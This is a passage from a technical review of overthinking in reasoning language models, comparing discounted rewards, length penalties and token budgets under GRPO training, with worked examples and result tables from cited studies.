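Measurements of overthinking can mistake useful checks for waste because they rely on hindsight. Suppose a model's first answer is right 70% of the time, and a 300-token check corrects enough mistakes to raise this to 90%. The measurements count the check as redundant in the 70% of cases where the first answer was right. But the model cannot identify those cases in advance, and skipping the check every time would lower its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Caldarella and colleagues found that stopping at the first right answer would improve accuracy by nearly 10 points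 on average across several multimodal models. This finding also relies on hindsight, because stopping there requires already knowing the right answer.

A fairer test would compare stopping with continuing when a model first writes a possible answer, averaging over both right and wrong answers. If continuing does not raise accuracy, the additional reasoning is wasted. Guan and colleagues come close by tracking how accuracy changes from one cut to the next in all trajectories. Early steps raised accuracy more often than they lowered it. Later steps mostly left it unchanged, and in some late stretches decreases outnumbered increases. This is good evidence that much of the late reasoning brings little benefit on average, though a few late steps may still correct a wrong answer.

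*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) also looks at what the steps do. It distinguishes an "Explorer" pattern, in which the model tries several branches, from a "Late Landing" pattern, in which it approaches the answer gradually and then keeps verifying it. Returning to an earlier answer in the Explorer pattern can justify more confidence in it, much as agreement between two independent calculations does. Hassid and colleagues found that shorter responses backtrack less often, even after accounting for total length, but this does not show which backtracks were necessary.

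Lu and colleagues' test identifies unnecessary steps, but only in tasks with a known set of states and a fixed format for each move. Nobody has such a list of states for an open-ended proof. In another experiment, *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) inserted a correct solution into the models' reasoning. The models often kept going, and one accepted the answer only after nearly 3,000 more tokens. Some checking is reasonable because a model can't be sure that an inserted solution is correct, but this much checking suggests that having an answer does little to make it stop.

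### Which observations fit an indifferent reward

Verbose overthinking on easy problems is the best example of a habit that can survive under outcome-only reward. Accuracy on these problems hardly depends on length, so the reward does little to shorten the responses. The reward does not explain where such habits came from, but the fine-tuning experiment shows that training examples can create them.

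Harmful overthinking and runs that end without an answer both lose reward, so they need a different explanation. The update rule probably explains why responses to unsolvable problems get longer, while responses on the parity task get longer because of a real gain in accuracy.

Zhai and colleagues argue that outcome-only reward does more than ignore length. They claim that under any such reward, no finite average stopping time is optimal, so overthinking follows from the reward whatever the model or training data. This cannot be true without further assumptions, because a model that is certain to be right after 30 tokens already earns the maximum reward, and a longer trajectory cannot earn more. The claim needs some assumption like the one that further reasoning always makes a right answer more likely. Guan and colleagues' measurements contradict that assumption, since they show flat and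 falling accuracy.

These measurements do not isolate the effect of the reward. All four models have outcome-based training somewhere in their history, but they also all reason at length, and one was trained directly on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary the reward while keeping the starting model, the data and the update rule the same.

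## Discounting: preferring the shortest of the successful methods

With a discount factor γ below 1, an outcome-only reward depends on length, so two methods that never fail can earn different rewards.

Suppose the two-option learner from Williams's paper discounts its reward by a factor γ of 0.999 per token, and again starts with a 0.3 probability of choosing the direct 30-token method over the roundabout 900-token one. From there, a direct attempt raises that probability by 0.068, and a roundabout attempt lowers it by 0.012. Without a discount, the two changes cancelled on average, but with the discount the probability rises by an average of about 0.012 per attempt at first and keeps drifting towards 1.

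A discount also separates direct models from wandering ones on the two-chain task. With γ = 0.999999, a model that nearly always takes more than a million steps earns less than 0.37, while a direct walk of four steps earns 0.999997.

GRPO usually gives each trajectory one reward, so engineers can multiply that reward by γ^(T−1), where T is the trajectory's length, before comparing answers. Four correct answers to one prompt all had an advantage of zero without a discount. The discount changes their advantages as follows.

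| Length in tokens | Reward, γ = 0.999 | Advantage | Reward, γ = 0.99999 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.971 | +0.97 | 0.9997 | +0.75 |
| 60 | 0.943 | +0.90 | 0.9994 | +0.73 |
| 900 | 0.407 | −0.45 | 0.991 | +0.21 |
| 4,000 | 0.018 | −1.43 | 0.961 | −1.69 |

At γ = 0.99999, the longest answer's reward is only 4% lower than the shortest's, but the advantages are about as large as at γ = 0.999 because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Even a very weak discount can therefore strongly favor shorter answers on prompts that the model always solves. In groups with both right and wrong answers, a weak discount has little effect because the advantages depend mostly on correctness.

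### Success first, then length

Ayoub and colleagues derive a formula for how a discount weighs success against length. Let p be the probability of a right answer within the token cap, and L the mean length of the successful trajectories. Only successful trajectories earn anything, so the expected discounted reward is

J = p · E[ γ^(T−1) | success ]

If γ is very close to 1, then γ^(T−1) is approximately 1 − (1 − γ)(T − 1). Averaging over the successful trajectories gives

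J ≈ p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

With γ = 0.9999 and solutions of a few hundred tokens, saving 100 tokens raises J by about 1%, roughly as much as improving the success rate from 90% to 91%. With γ = 0.99999, the same saving raises J by only about 0.1%. The closer γ is to 1, the less length matters relative to the success rate.

With a token cap of H, the error in this approximation is at most (1 − γ)² · (H − 1)(H − 2)/2. For a cap of 4,096 tokens, γ must be above about 0.99997 to guarantee an error below 0.01. The actual error is much smaller if most trajectories end well before the cap.

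The length L in this formula covers only successful trajectories. A wrong answer gets zero reward whether it takes 25 tokens or 25,000, so discounting, unlike a per-token penalty, does not directly favor shorter failures. Failed attempts may still get shorter if what the model learns from the problems it solves carries over to the ones it fails.

### Three policies and Blackwell optimality

Too strong a discount can favor a short method that fails more often. Ayoub and colleagues illustrate this with three policies. Two always succeed, in three or four steps. The first takes the fourth step with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8 (the paper leaves these numbers general). The third policy always stops after two steps and is right 90% of the time.

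| Policy | Success rate | Mean steps | Reward, γ = 1 | Reward, γ = 0.99 | Reward, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually three steps | 100% | 3.2 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.614 |
| Usually four steps | 100% | 3.8 | 1 | 0.972 | 0.538 |
| Hasty | 90% | 2 | 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.720 |

Without a discount, the two reliable policies tie. With any γ between 0 and 1, the shorter one scores higher. But if γ is below about 0.915, where 0.8γ² + 0.2γ³ equals 0.9γ, the hasty policy scores higher than both.

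In 1962, the mathematician David Blackwell introduced a stricter standard that rules out such hasty policies. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some value up to, but not including, 1. In the example, only the policy that usually takes three steps meets this standard. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, stress that a policy can be optimal at one discount factor without being Blackwell-optimal, as the hasty policy is at 0.8. They define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. In the example, this threshold is about 0.915.

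Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest success rate available and, among the policies with that rate, the shortest successful trajectories. The proof compares two policies using the formula for J:

- If a rival had a higher success rate, its advantage would remain as γ approached 1, while the effect of length shrank to nothing. The rival would eventually win.
- If a rival had the same success rate but shorter successful trajectories, the length term would decide. It shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, but the approximation error shrinks faster, in proportion to (1 − γ)², so the rival would again win for γ close enough to 1.

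A Blackwell-optimal policy exists if there are finitely many policies. The difference between two policies' discounted rewards is a polynomial in γ, so it changes sign only finitely many times. With finitely many policies, the ranking therefore changes for the last time at some γ below 1 and stays fixed between that value and 1.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

The threshold for γ rises with the hasty policy's accuracy. If that policy were right 99% of the time, γ would have to exceed about 0.992 for the reliable policy to have the higher expected return. At 99.9%, γ would have to exceed about 0.9992.

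Longer solutions also need a γ closer to 1 to earn more than guessing. In the parity task from Tsilivis and colleagues, a one-token guess earns 0.5 on average and a 50-token solution earns about γ^49, so a γ below about 0.986 would favor guessing. If the solution took 1,000 tokens, that threshold would be about 0.9993.

Nobody can know the threshold for a real problem in advance. Ayoub and colleagues derive a general upper bound on it, but the bound is far too cautious for practical use. For a problem with five states, one starting point and no randomness in the environment, it guarantees the result only if γ is within about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴³ of 1. For a finite set of problems, the highest individual threshold works for all of them, but it is also unknown.

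Assuming a finite set of policies is also a serious restriction. A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so it may be able to trade a tiny amount of accuracy for a shorter solution. There is then no fixed gap in accuracy between the most reliable policy and the others, so the best policy at any γ below 1 may be slightly less reliable than the most reliable one. On the two-chain task, no model is the most reliable, because every model can be made slightly more reliable.

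Ayoub and colleagues respond that many systems run a trained model by always choosing its most probable token. Under a token cap, there are only finitely many such policies, so a threshold exists too. But training maximises the reward of sampled trajectories, and the policy that is best when sampled may not be best when it always chooses its most probable token.

The theorem describes optimal policies but does not establish whether training reaches one. Ayoub and colleagues warn that if the policy changes too fast under a discount, the model can collapse, learning to stop early and forgetting how to reason. GRPO adds to this concern because it divides by the standard deviation, so choosing a γ very close to 1 does not make the pressure on length correspondingly weak.

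### Training with a discounted reward

The best evidence on what training does reach comes from the same paper's experiments. Ayoub and colleagues trained four language models with GRPO, with and without a discount, using the reward

R = γ^K · (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + formatting reward

Here K counts only the tokens between the tags that mark the model's reasoning, so the final answer and the required tags are not discounted. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out required tags or shortened the answer, for instance by dropping zeros from a long integer.

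To prevent collapse, the researchers penalized the model for moving away from a reference copy, which they regularly replaced with the current model. They also adjusted the number of trajectories per prompt where necessary, since a model that writes less would otherwise train on fewer tokens.

They recommend lowering γ until training accuracy starts to fall below that of the undiscounted model. For each result, they report the model with the shortest answers among those that at least matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy.

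| Model | Test | Accuracy without → with discount | Mean tokens without → with discount | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% → 91.1% | 218 → 170 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% → 81.1% | 125 → 109 | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% → 64.6% | 491 → 385 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% → 24.8% | 328 → 258 | −22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% → 61.0% | 1,134 → 716 | −37% |
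| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% → 19.3% | 1,264 → 800 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% → 29.9% | 554 → 318 | −43% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% → 35.7% | 1,060 → 708 | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% → 59.5% | 737 → 582 | −21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% → 10.7% | 891 → 700 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% → 27.4% | 522 → 437 | −16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% → 34.8% | 798 → 684 | −14% |

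This comparison changes mainly the reward and keeps the starting model, prompts and update rule the same, so it is good evidence that training with an outcome-only reward leaves unnecessary tokens in a model's answers. The shorter answers were about as accurate on nearly every test, although accuracy fell slightly on the Olympiad problems for both larger models.

The apparent gains in accuracy deserve less weight. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement amounts to 1.6 more correct answers per run. The close match on GSM8K and MATH is also partly due to the selection rule, which excluded every discount that lowered training accuracy. In separate runs with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounts always shortened responses but sometimes made them less accurate.

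All these models wrote fairly short answers to begin with, averaging at most about 1,300 tokens. The trajectories in which Guan and colleagues measured overthinking averaged about 8,300 tokens. A discount that works at 500 tokens may be too strong at 8,000. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 500 tokens gets a reward of about 0.61, and one of 8,000 tokens gets about 0.0003.

### Choosing the order of a search

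Discounting can also favor one method over others when all of them need to backtrack. Yang and colleagues study this with the hidden-tree task from *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*. The model sees only the nodes it visits and whether each one is a junction, a dead end or the goal. It can move down to any of a node's k children or back up.

Training starts with every move equally probable and an undiscounted reward for reaching the goal. The first stage uses one-level trees. The model learns to back out of dead ends and avoid branches it has tried, until it almost always succeeds. On deeper trees, however, its success rate is at most of the order of 1/k^(l−1), where k is the number of branches per node and l is the number of levels. The model hasn't learned to move up from a junction after trying all its children. A one-level tree never requires this,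 because its only junction is the root.

The second stage uses two-level trees, which do require it. Yang and colleagues freeze most of the weights and train only the part that uses the record of tried moves to lower those moves' scores. Once every child's score is low enough, moving up becomes the most probable choice. They prove that the trained model then finds the goal with probability at least 1 − ε in any tree of up to L levels if each junction has k children. This stage takes at most on the order of k^L / (η · ε^1.1) updates, where η is the learning rate.

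In the resulting depth-first search, the model picks among the untried branches at random. If every branch is equally likely to lead to the goal, no other method that always succeeds has a shorter expected path, so the order in which the model tries the branches does not matter.

The order does matter if some branches are more likely to hold the goal than others. Suppose a one-level tree has three branches, which hold the goal with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model needs one step if its first choice is right, three if its second is, and five if its third is.

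| Search order | Success rate | Expected steps | Reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest branch first | 100% | 2 | 0.909 |
| Random order | 100% | 3 | 0.822 |
| Least likely branch first | 100% | 4 | 0.737 |

Without a discount, all three orders earn 1. Yang and colleagues prove that searching the most likely untried branch first gives a shorter expected path than any other method that always succeeds. With any γ strictly between 0 and 1, it also ranks above all other methods that always succeed.

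A strong discount could still favor a method that skips unlikely branches. To rule this out, the proof requires γ to lie between 1 − C · q^L and 1, where q is the probability of the least likely branch at each junction and C is a positive constant. In this range, the ranked search is the best of all methods, including those that sometimes fail. Deeper trees and less likely branches need a γ closer to 1, because the last unexplored part of the tree is then less likely to contain the goal, which makes visiting it harder to justify.

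This result concerns the best policy, while the proof about training covers only equally likely branches and an undiscounted reward. For unequal branches, the evidence about training comes from an experiment with γ = 0.9, three branches per junction and trees of up to three levels, in which Yang and colleagues report that the model learned the ranked search. With the probabilities they used, their guarantee that this search is optimal holds only for γ above about 0.985. The experiment suggests that the guarantee's condition on γ is stricter than necessary and that a stronger discount can also work.

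### Discounting by the turn

For an agent that acts in several turns, a discount can apply per turn instead of per token. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to guess a number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the target was higher or lower. Smaller discount factors led to fewer guesses. At γ = 0.9, the model discovered binary search, which starts near the middle and halves the remaining range each time. That method needs at most six guesses and averages 4.86.

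In a sample game, a model trained at γ = 0.999 used all ten attempts without finding the number and repeated a guess. This is the clearest example of a discount changing a language model's method. But the weakly discounted model lost reward by failing, so the discount did more than favor one of several equally successful methods.

Liu and colleagues also explain why discounts are uncommon in this kind of training. Many researchers apply GRPO to an entire interaction as if it were a single action, which leaves no separate turns to discount. They encourage efficiency by tuning the maximum number of turns instead. Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by discounting the trajectory's total reward.

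The effect was smaller in a web research agent. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent that works over many rounds and keeps a running report as its memory. Each round of a successful trajectory earns γ^(T−t), where t is the round, T is the last round and γ is 0.995. The third round of a five-round success earns 0.990, and the third round of a twenty-round success earns 0.918. The final round always earns the full reward, so the discount mainly affects early rounds.

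The discounted agent averaged 18.04 rounds, 5.7% fewer than the 19.13 of an agent trained without the discount. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 49.1%, compared with 48.3% for the other agent, although it did slightly worse on two of them. Before reinforcement learning, the agent averaged 16.45 rounds and 45.5% accuracy, so reinforcement learning lengthened the research in both cases, and the discount removed about 40% of the increase. The discount depends only on the number of rounds, so it does not penalize the tokens the agent writes within each one.

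## Length penalties and token budgets

Rather than discount the reward, engineers more often add a length term to it, either a penalty or a budget that the model should stay within. The results depend heavily on whether wrong answers are also penalized for length, and on how the update rule then changes the penalty.

### Five ways to put a price on length

In the formulas below, C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and T is the trajectory's length in tokens. The simplest reward subtracts a fixed charge c for every token:

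R = C − c · T

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) penalizes a response in proportion to its length as a share of the maximum length. With a coefficient of 0.1 and a maximum of 4,096 tokens, each token lowers the reward by about 0.000024.

The charge can instead depend on the other answers to the same prompt. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used such a charge for its model Kimi k1.5. As Li and colleagues give the formula, a right answer earns

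R = 1 + λ · (0.5 − (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min))

where T_min and T_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group and λ sets the strength. The bonus is λ/2 at the shortest length and turns into a loss of λ/2 at the longest. A wrong answer suffers the same loss if it is long but gets no bonus for being short.

A multiplier affects only right answers, because a wrong answer earns zero whatever its length. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use

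R = C · (1 − α · σ((T − m) / s))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.9, and every correct answer gets between 0.8 and 1.

Li and colleagues' own method, GR³, divides the reward by 1 + α · T/(mean length of the group), where T is the response's length. With their α of 0.33, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.75, and one twice as long gets 0.60. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes rounds of reasoning instead of tokens. Its model reasons in up to five rounds and summarizes its progress between them. A correct answer after n rounds gets a reward of 1 − ((n − 1)/5)², which is 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five.

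Other rewards set a target length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each prompt and charge for missing the target N in either direction:

R = C − 0.0003 · |N − T|

One variant sets a maximum length. A correct answer gets a reward of 0.5 at that length, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer, and a wrong answer gets zero. *DAPO* instead applies no penalty until an answer comes within a set distance of the maximum length. The penalty then rises steadily until the answer reaches the maximum.

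Finally, the budget can shrink during training. Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, set the budget at training step t to

B(t) = B₀ · g^⌊t/K⌋

so it shrinks by a factor g every K steps. With g = 0.7, three cuts take a budget of 256 tokens to 179, 125 and 87. The length reward peaks when the answer exactly fills the budget and falls to zero at twice the budget. It also falls for shorter answers, so the model learns to fill the budget rather than to be as brief as possible.

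### Charging wrong answers as well as right ones

Suppose one method is right 90% of the time and uses 4,000 tokens, and another is right 60% of the time and uses 500. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the first scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.50 and the second scores 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. The less accurate method scores higher whenever the penalty exceeds about 0.000086 per token.

Multiplying the reward by a length factor does not remove this danger. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 − 0.0001 · T, where T is the number of tokens, and a wrong answer gets zero, the accurate method averages 0.54 and the hasty one 0.57. The hasty method starts to score higher at a penalty of about 0.000091 per token, only slightly above the previous threshold.

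A limit on the total penalty protects the accurate method. Under Arora and Zanette's formula with α = 0.2, the accurate method earns at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while the hasty method earns at most 0.60. They also prove that the best policy under their reward always answers correctly. But they assume that every prompt has a correct response and that the model can learn to give any response to any prompt. Under those assumptions, the model never has to trade accuracy for brevity.

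The multiplier makes a large difference on problems that the model usually fails. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of answering correctly if it works for 8,000 tokens, and no chance if it gives up at once, which uses almost no tokens.

| Price per token | Who pays | Score for trying | Score for giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | All answers | −0.70 | 0 |
| 0.00002 | All answers | −0.06 | 0 |
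| 0.0001 | Right answers only | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.00002 | Right answers only | 0.084 | 0 |

If a length penalty applies to every answer, giving up is better than trying whenever the chance of success is smaller than the total penalty. Applying the penalty only to correct answers makes trying better, as long as a correct answer still earns some reward after the penalty.

A long token target in L1 discourages the model from giving up early, but it can also make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. With a target of 3,900 tokens, a right answer of 500 tokens scores −0.02, while a wrong answer of exactly 3,900 tokens scores 0.

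Li and colleagues compared additive and multiplicative length penalties in training. With the additive penalty, the model's answers shortened rapidly and its task reward fell at every strength they tried, while with the multiplicative penalty the task reward kept improving. Their algebra explains why. An additive reward always gives a difference in length the same weight λ, whereas a multiplicative reward weights it by the task reward, which is zero for a wrong answer.

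Li and colleagues acknowledge that if every answer is either right or wrong, an additive length penalty on right answers alone is equivalent to multiplying the reward. The distinction matters for graded rewards, such as a quality score for a chat response. They tried applying an additive penalty only above a quality threshold, and every threshold gave worse results than training without a penalty. With GR³, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised its score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 while its responses stayed at about 1,180 tokens. Plain GRPO reached 90.6 and doubled the response length.

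### Why a smaller penalty can be just as strong

GRPO can cancel the size of a length penalty because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. When every answer to a prompt is right, the rewards differ only because of length. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of c per token. Four right answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens then have a mean reward of 1 − 2,500c and a standard deviation of about 1,118c. The shortest answer is 1,500c above the mean, so its advantage is 1,500c / 1,118c, or about 1.34, for any positive c. A very weak discount has a strong effect on such groups for the same reason.

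A single wrong answer in the group restores the effect of the charge. The table shows advantages when only right answers pay.

| Answer | All four right, any charge | One wrong answer added, c = 0.00001 | One wrong answer added, c = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1.34 | +0.54 | +0.95 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | +0.45 | +0.51 | +0.63 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | −0.45 | +0.49 | +0.32 |
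| Right, 4,000 tokens | −1.34 | +0.46 | 0 |
| Wrong | – | −2.00 | −1.90 |

With a small length penalty, if one answer is wrong and the other four are right, training makes all four right answers more likely. If all the answers are right, training lowers the probability of the longest one about as strongly as it raises the probability of the shortest.

If the length penalty also applies to wrong answers, the same happens in groups where every answer is wrong. The shortest wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.34, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. This may be why Li and colleagues found no safe strength for an additive penalty. If the penalty multiplies the reward instead, all the wrong answers get zero reward and none has an advantage.

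Arora and Zanette identified and tested this problem. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so if the rewards of correct answers are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer gets an advantage of √3, about 1.73, whatever the value of α. When they trained with this division, answers shortened quickly and accuracy fell sharply.

To solve this, they subtract the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward and do not divide the difference by anything. For the four correct answers above, a length penalty of 0.00001 gives the shortest one an advantage of 0.02, and a penalty ten times as large gives it an advantage of 0.2.

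GR³ keeps the division but discards groups in which every answer gets the maximum reward. In the remaining groups, a correct answer of average length should not get a negative advantage, so Li and colleagues choose the largest α that meets this condition at least 99.9% of the time in a short trial at the start of training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, recalculate the penalty for every group. They estimate the best length for the prompt and charge right answers only for tokens beyond it, at the highest price that leaves no right answer with a negative advantage:

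price per excess token = share of wrong answers / (largest excess − mean excess)

Suppose the best length is 2,000 tokens and the group consists of the four right answers above and one wrong one. The right answers exceed the best length by 0, 0, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and the wrong answer's excess counts as zero. The mean excess is 600 tokens, so the penalty per excess token is 0.2/(2,000 − 600), or about 0.00014. The longest right answer then earns 0.71, the same as the group's average reward. If every answer is right, the penalty is zero.

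In an ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a fixed coefficient gave an average of 3,644 tokens and 57.5% accuracy, while the full method gave 5,169 tokens and 61.9% accuracy.

*InftyThink+* and *Train Long, Think Short* both keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *InftyThink+*, when all the answers in a group are right but took different numbers of rounds, they can therefore have large advantages even if the penalty is small. Yan and colleagues' multiplier protects attempts at problems the model fails, but it does not prevent these large advantages.

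### Tokens saved and changes in accuracy

Some of the comparisons below are with the starting model, before any further training, and the rest are with models that had similar reinforcement learning but no length term.

| Source | Model and test | Compared with | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.1 | R1-Distill 7B, MATH | Starting model | about 4,000 → 2,800 | about 1 point lower |
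| Li and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B, AIME 2025 | Plain GRPO | 12,540 → 8,582 | 44.7% → 46.9% |
| Li and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B, MATH500 | Plain GRPO | 5,006 → 1,764 | 92.1% → 94.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | R1-Distill 1.5B, three tests | Starting model | 9,980 → 5,169 | 60.7% → 61.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B, AIME 2025 | Starting model | 14,829 → 9,277 | 35.0% → 40.8% |
| Yan and colleagues | R1-Distill 1.5B, four tests | Same method, no length term | 20,020 → 10,660 | 54.0% → 50.6% |
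| Hammoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | Starting model | 258 → 89 | 83.6% → 86.2% |

Every method cut token use by at least 30%, so these models were writing far more than they needed for roughly the same accuracy. The accuracy gains are harder to interpret, because reinforcement learning for right answers usually raises accuracy by itself, so comparing with the starting model overstates the effect of the length term. SmartThinker's gain on AIME 2025 is also just seven more right answers out of 120, from four attempts at each of 30 problems.

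Some of the token savings come from reinforcement learning itself. In Arora and Zanette's experiments, answers became shorter even with α = 0. They suggest this may be because the models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and had never had reinforcement learning before, or because the training problems were too easy. The run with α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens than the α = 0 run on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME 2024.

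Hammoud and colleagues compared a model trained on a shrinking token budget with one trained on the final budget of 87 tokens from the start. The fixed budget gave 82.7% on GSM8K, slightly below the untrained model, while the shrinking budget gave 86.2% at nearly the same length. The gap was wider on reworded versions of such problems, where the fixed budget gave 77.7% and the shrinking budget 85.0%. The order of training therefore matters even when the final budget is the same. A model seems better able to shorten its solutions if it first learns to solve the problems at length.

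A length penalty can also change the content of the reasoning. Hu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning in answers to 50 MATH500 problems. After training with the penalty, the share that made key progress rose from 6% to 16%, and the share that explored alternatives fell from 87% to 77%, which was still most of the reasoning.

### Accuracy losses on hard problems

A fixed length cap tends to lower accuracy on hard problems first. Li and colleagues trained models with a rule that gave no reward for correct answers over a length limit.

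| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No length term | 41.0% | 87.2% |
| 8,000-token limit | 34.8% | 87.6% |
| 4,000-token limit | 32.5% | 86.5% |

The limits hardly affected accuracy on MATH500, but on the harder AIME problems accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points with the looser limit and 8.5 with the tighter one. A series of models called ThinkPrune shows a pattern similar to Li and colleagues' results. In Hu and colleagues' tests, tightening its cap from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000 tokens reduced accuracy on AIME 2025 from 22.5% to 20.0% and 16.7%, and on MATH500 from 84.1% to 84.0% and 83.3%. The AIME differences in these tests are only a few answers each.

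Multipliers can cause such losses too. Yan and colleagues' efficiency reward lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 7.0 points on AIME 2024. This is unsurprising because their formula can give a higher expected reward to a short attempt that succeeds less often. If a problem takes five rounds and the model solves it half the time, the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18, while a one-round attempt that succeeds 20% of the time has an expected reward of 0.20.

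In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) argue that accuracy falls because of poor optimisation, not because of simple length caps. They keep a plain cap but make several changes to the update rule, including normalising rewards over a whole batch instead of within each group. They report cutting length by more than 70% with higher accuracy than all earlier methods they compared.

Li and colleagues' tests of the released DLER models partly support this. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.8% on AIME 2025, above the starting model's 23.6% but below the 31.4% that plain GRPO reached. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.6%, below its starting model's 39.4%, but used less than a quarter of the tokens. It beat its starting model on two easier tests. Better optimisation can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy, but very short answers still seem to reduce accuracy on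 the hardest problems.

### Adapting the price to difficulty

A length penalty that suits grade-school arithmetic may be far too large for competition mathematics. Arora and Zanette address this by comparing each answer's length with the lengths of other correct answers to the same prompt. A 9,000-token answer to a hard problem then receives only a small penalty if most correct answers are about as long.

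Li and colleagues object that dividing by the standard deviation of the lengths can make the penalty too large on easy prompts. Suppose α = 0.2 and an answer is 20 tokens longer than average. If the lengths have a standard deviation of 10 tokens, as they might on an easy prompt, the extra 20 tokens reduce the reward by about 0.076. If the standard deviation is 2,000 tokens, they reduce it by about 0.0005. GR³ avoids this problem by dividing by the mean length, which does not approach zero when the answers are similar in length.

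When Li and colleagues trained with Arora and Zanette's formula at α = 0.2, accuracy stayed at 41.3% on AIME 2024 but fell to 60.5% on MATH500. Even at α = 0.01, it was only 76.0% on MATH500. This is weak evidence against the original method. Li and colleagues say all their experiments used the standard GRPO advantage, which includes the division that Arora and Zanette deliberately left out. The cancellation caused by that division would produce a large loss even at such a small α. Li and colleagues also evaluated the model after 800 training steps, while Arora and Zanette trained for 100.

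SmartThinker instead tries to find the length at which an answer is most likely to be right. It assumes that the lengths of all answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and that the lengths of right answers follow another, with μ₂ and σ₂. If σ₁ is larger than σ₂, the best length is

(σ₁² · μ₂ − σ₂² · μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

For example, if all answers average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and right answers average 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500, the estimated best length is about 2,700 tokens. If right answers tend to be longer than average, the estimate rises and the penalty applies to fewer answers. Hu and colleagues call the assumption that lengths follow a bell curve highly idealized, and with only eight answers per prompt the estimate must be noisy.

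Other methods adjust the length penalty according to accuracy. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes Short-RL, which penalizes length only in correct answers and turns the penalty off when accuracy in a batch drops. Another method in the survey continually adjusts the penalty's strength to the model's accuracy. GRPO-λ applies a length penalty only to the groups with the highest share of correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) presents GRPO-λ as a response to a common failure in which accuracy suddenly collapses early in training as answers get shorter. According to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), it was still an open question why applying the length penalty only to correct answers helps prevent such collapses.

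These methods differ in how they handle prompts the model always answers correctly, where an outcome-only reward does least to remove unnecessary steps. GRPO-λ concentrates its penalty on groups with many right answers, while GR³ and SmartThinker provide no training signal from groups in which every answer is right. They shorten reasoning on these prompts only if the effect carries over from prompts the model sometimes gets wrong. The large reductions in length on MATH500 suggest that it does. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also reports that models trained to be brief on mathematics alone wrote shorter answers in science, programming and other areas, with little loss of accuracy.

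### Length control in released models

Moonshot AI used a group-relative length penalty in the full-scale training run for Kimi k1.5. When Li and colleagues tried the same formula in their own setup, training collapsed, which they attribute to the additive penalty on wrong answers. Since the formula worked for Kimi k1.5, the collapse must also depend on the rest of the training setup.

Long reasoning was still a problem for some developers at the end of 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists token efficiency among the model's limitations, because the model typically needed longer trajectories than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce answers of the same quality. DeepSeek also developed a high-compute variant, V3.2-Speciale, which reached gold-medal level at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics.

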